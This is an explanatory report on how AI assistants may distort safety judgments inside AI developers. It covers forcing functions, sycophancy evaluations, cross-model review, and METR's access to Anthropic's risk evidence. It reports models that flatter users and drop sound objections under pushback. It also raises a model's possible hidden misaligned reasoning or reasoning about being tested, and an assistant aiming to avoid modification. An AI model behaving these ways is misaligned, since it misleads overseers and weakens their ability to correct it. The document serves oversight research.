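*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, summarises the experiments. When people faced a single decision, withholding information or making them commit to a judgment first reduced overreliance more reliably than explaining the AI's recommendation did. Explanations sometimes led people to accept wrong recommendations. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. The evaluation lead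 could read the explanation about the timeout in a minute, but checking it meant spending an hour or two in the logs, about as long as settling the question without an assistant.

Forcing functions do not always work. In an experiment where 373 participants assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. This task is closer to a safety judgment than most, since participants had to judge how likely a future harm was. The failure was clearest among people with a low "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy thinking hard. AI researchers presumably do enjoy it, but they may not have time to think hard before a release.

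People often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome, and too much interruption can make their work worse. The time these steps take depends on how often a company requires them. If a team asks its assistant 60 questions a day, writing a ten-minute note for each would take ten hours. If a release depends on only a dozen of those questions, writing notes for just those would take two hours.

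The lead should keep her note out of the conversation, so that the assistant cannot simply agree with it.

A collection of such notes would also let a company measure its assistant's influence, at least on questions that somebody later settles. Suppose staff are right 80% of the time before they ask. The assistant corrects 30% of their wrong judgments and spoils 5% of their right ones. The change in accuracy is:

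0.20 × 30% − 0.80 × 5% = 6% − 4% = 2 percentage points

The assistant is useful on average, but it could still make the company less cautious. For example, ten of every 100 judgments might originally be too reassuring and ten too alarming. If the assistant corrects three of each but adds four new errors, all reassuring, then eleven judgments will be too reassuring and seven too alarming. A manager who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement, because total errors fell from 20 to 18.

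### Asking for the opposing case

One forcing function requires users to think of their own reasons why an AI's suggestion might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that it significantly reduced overreliance compared with an interface that only explained the suggestion.

Having the assistant write the objections is easier but probably less informative. A capable model can argue against almost anything, so an objection from it is little evidence of a real problem. The lead would learn more from an objection that included a fact she could check, such as that a timeout in the test software does not always spoil a run. Specific questions may also work better than a general request for criticism. Greenblatt's assistant pointed out the cheating only when he asked about it.

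In the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used, examples chosen to contradict people's guesses helped less than random ones. A researcher testing her view of a monitor might therefore do better to have a simple script draw twenty transcripts at random than to ask her assistant for twenty that contradict her view.

An AI tool can also help by breaking its analysis into steps and assumptions that the user can edit. *AI Watchdog* reports that this made data analyses easier for people to check and steer. In the release decision, such a tool could list "exclude runs with a timeout" as an assumption, and the lead could switch it off and see the catch rate fall from 95.9% to 93%. Showing only part of a solution is less clearly useful. It reduced people's reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution reduced it more.

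Most of this evidence comes from isolated decisions. *AI Watchdog* identifies no test of cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulative design in long conversations, although staff at AI developers often work with an assistant for hours.

### Training models to be less sycophantic

A developer can also change the assistant, for example by rewarding it less for pleasing users. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to adjust the model's training and standing instructions to make it less sycophantic. By July 2025, it had not published technical details of the changes or arranged for outsiders to verify them, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

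That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's half in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. An agent based on Claude played users in thousands of simulated conversations. Five of the six models, including both of Anthropic's, struggled with sycophancy to some degree; OpenAI's o3 was the exception. In the worst cases, a model first questioned a user's apparent delusion and suggested seeking help, but became encouraging after the user ignored this for a few turns. An assistant that gives way like this might abandon a sound objection if a researcher kept arguing with it.

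The scores are only a rough guide. Claude Opus 4 graded the conversations, including its own, and Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute values mean little because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

Jiang and colleagues' 2026 measurements suggest newer models are still sycophantic. Even the lowest rate they found, 5% of answers changed to suit the user, is a problem for a team that asks many questions. A team that asked such a model 20 questions, each time hoping for the opposite of the model's usual answer, would have a 64% chance of getting the answer it hoped for at least once, assuming the answers are independent.

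Chen and colleagues' agents reduced sycophancy in small models, so training can help on the benchmarks researchers choose. But training may remove obvious flattery first, because raters notice it. Georgetown Law reports a warning from AI experts that models may develop more skilful sycophancy that is harder to detect.

Under OpenAI's model specification, the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. Two colleagues could check this by asking the same question about the twelve odd runs in separate conversations, one hoping they are test faults and the other hoping they are real misses. If the assistant agrees with both, neither answer is much use. If it gives both the same answer, it is probably not just telling them what they want to hear, but it could still be wrong about the timeout.

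Training against sycophancy does nothing about these honest mistakes. It might even make them more persuasive, because people may trust an assistant more if it sometimes disagrees with them.

### A second model as a reader

A team could also give its assistant's work to a model from another developer. The benefit depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. Suppose that each misses a proportion *m* of the flawed summaries it reads, and that *c* is the correlation between their misses, with 0 meaning that the misses are independent and 1 that both models always miss the same summaries. The chance that both miss a given flaw is:

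*m*² + *c* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

If each model misses 20% of the flaws, the share missed by both is 4% when *c* is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1. In the last case, the second model catches no flaws that the first missed, so using it only gives people a false sense of security.

The correlation probably varies with the kind of error. If an assistant has an unintended aim of avoiding modification, a rival company's model has no obvious reason to share that aim, so it may be a good check. It is likely to be a worse check on overly generous readings of a test result, because training on people's ratings can teach models from different companies to sound convincing in similar ways. If the lead tells both models what she hopes to hear, both may flatter her. The 2025 exercise found familiar forms of sycophancy in every model from both companies.

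A developer could estimate the correlation by planting known flaws in old reports and counting how many each model misses, alone and together.

The second model should not see the first one's verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which eight language models graded texts, sometimes alongside random scores that the researchers presented as genuine earlier evaluations. These scores measurably influenced seven of the eight models. In a paired experiment, the models' accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points and their agreement with wrong earlier verdicts rose by 7.3. The effect was weaker and less consistent for code review than for other kinds of text.

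A team that sent an unreleased model's transcripts to a competitor would also give away confidential information. Anthropic and OpenAI did not face this problem because the models they tested were already public.

### What METR could see and question

Outside reviewers can form judgments without the company's staff. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage risk report. It saw redacted and unredacted drafts, asked questions about them and received further non-public evidence. METR doubted Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic did not specify which tasks the claim covered, and METR did not think it applied to simple reasoning about misaligned goals or about whether the model was being tested. The model could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the company's tests revealing it. These doubts slightly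 lowered METR's confidence, but METR agreed that the risk was low.

The evidence was harder to assess in METR's review of the February 2026 risk report, the same review that criticised the staff survey. The report relied heavily on material outsiders could not see, such as Anthropic's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had received some of this material through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public version.

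METR had much more access for the August report. It sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated how much AI development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

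This is good evidence that outsiders with access can reach a different judgment from the company's. But they published it in November, almost four months after the date it applied to, and Anthropic's redactions make the findings hard to check. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

More access would not settle every disagreement, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) worries that it is premature to talk of verifying companies' safety claims when there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Without such methods, outside reviewers face the same fuzzy, hard-to-supervise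 tasks as the developer's staff.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists who work inside a developer. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

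Six days later, more than 100 researchers and practitioners set out minimum requirements for such a scheme in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. They also wanted evaluators to have editorial control, protection from retaliation and no other significant business with the company.

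Anthropic has gone further towards this than OpenAI. In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably, as the table shows. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

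| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
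| Publication | No veto by Anthropic; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Results on released models only; a board committee receives the full findings |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture to work as an evaluator and already runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. The joint group seems to conflict with the open letter's condition about other business.

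Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but does not think the programme fulfils Altman's promise.

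These limits matter for finding out whether an assistant has changed a safety judgment. A reviewer would need early drafts, the questions staff put to the model, and frank accounts of why they changed their minds. Much of that is likely to be in OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says none of the assessors can read them. The four assessments also concern the company's models, monitoring and tests, and none sets out to examine how employees form their beliefs.

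### When reviewers use the same assistants

METR takes no payment for its reviews, but it accepts access and free use of models from the companies it works with. During the autumn assessment, Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny. This makes sense, since a small team could hardly get through a large company's records in eleven weeks without help. Nothing suggests the arrangement distorted METR's findings, which were less reassuring than Anthropic's.

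It does let the same error reach both organisations. Suppose Anthropic has Claude sort thousands of work records by how much of each task AI did, and a reviewer has Claude sort them again. If the two sets of labels agree closely, that would show that Claude is consistent, but the labels could still be wrong. The correlation *c* in the formula above might then be close to 1, even though the reviewer is independent of the company in every other respect.

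Reviewers can reduce this problem by labelling a random sample by hand. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 100 has less than a 1% chance of missing them all. This works for common errors, but it would probably miss a single mislabelled transcript on which a conclusion depends. Reviewers could also report which model did which part of the analysis. The open letter's conditions do not mention evaluators' own assistants, though its demand for transparency about methods could cover them.

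### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

The large developers publish frameworks that name the dangerous capabilities they test for. Georgetown Law notes that in April 2025, OpenAI removed mass manipulation from the risks its framework requires it to assess before release. OpenAI planned to address persuasion through its model specification and its rules for users instead. By contrast, in September 2025 Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 3 Pro are an example of how a company can test for this.

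Anthropic's risk reports treat the subject as a form of sabotage, but their only pathway specifically about decisions concerns governments.

None of these approaches requires a developer to measure how its models affect its own staff. To do that, a developer could withhold the assistant from some reviewers, chosen at random, and compare their ratings of the same evidence with those of colleagues who used it. With 16 reviewers in each group, an increase from 50% to 60% in the share favouring release would be too small to distinguish from chance, so the developer would need to pool the results of many decisions. Tests on volunteers are a poor substitute because volunteers lack the staff's expertise and months of experience with the assistant.
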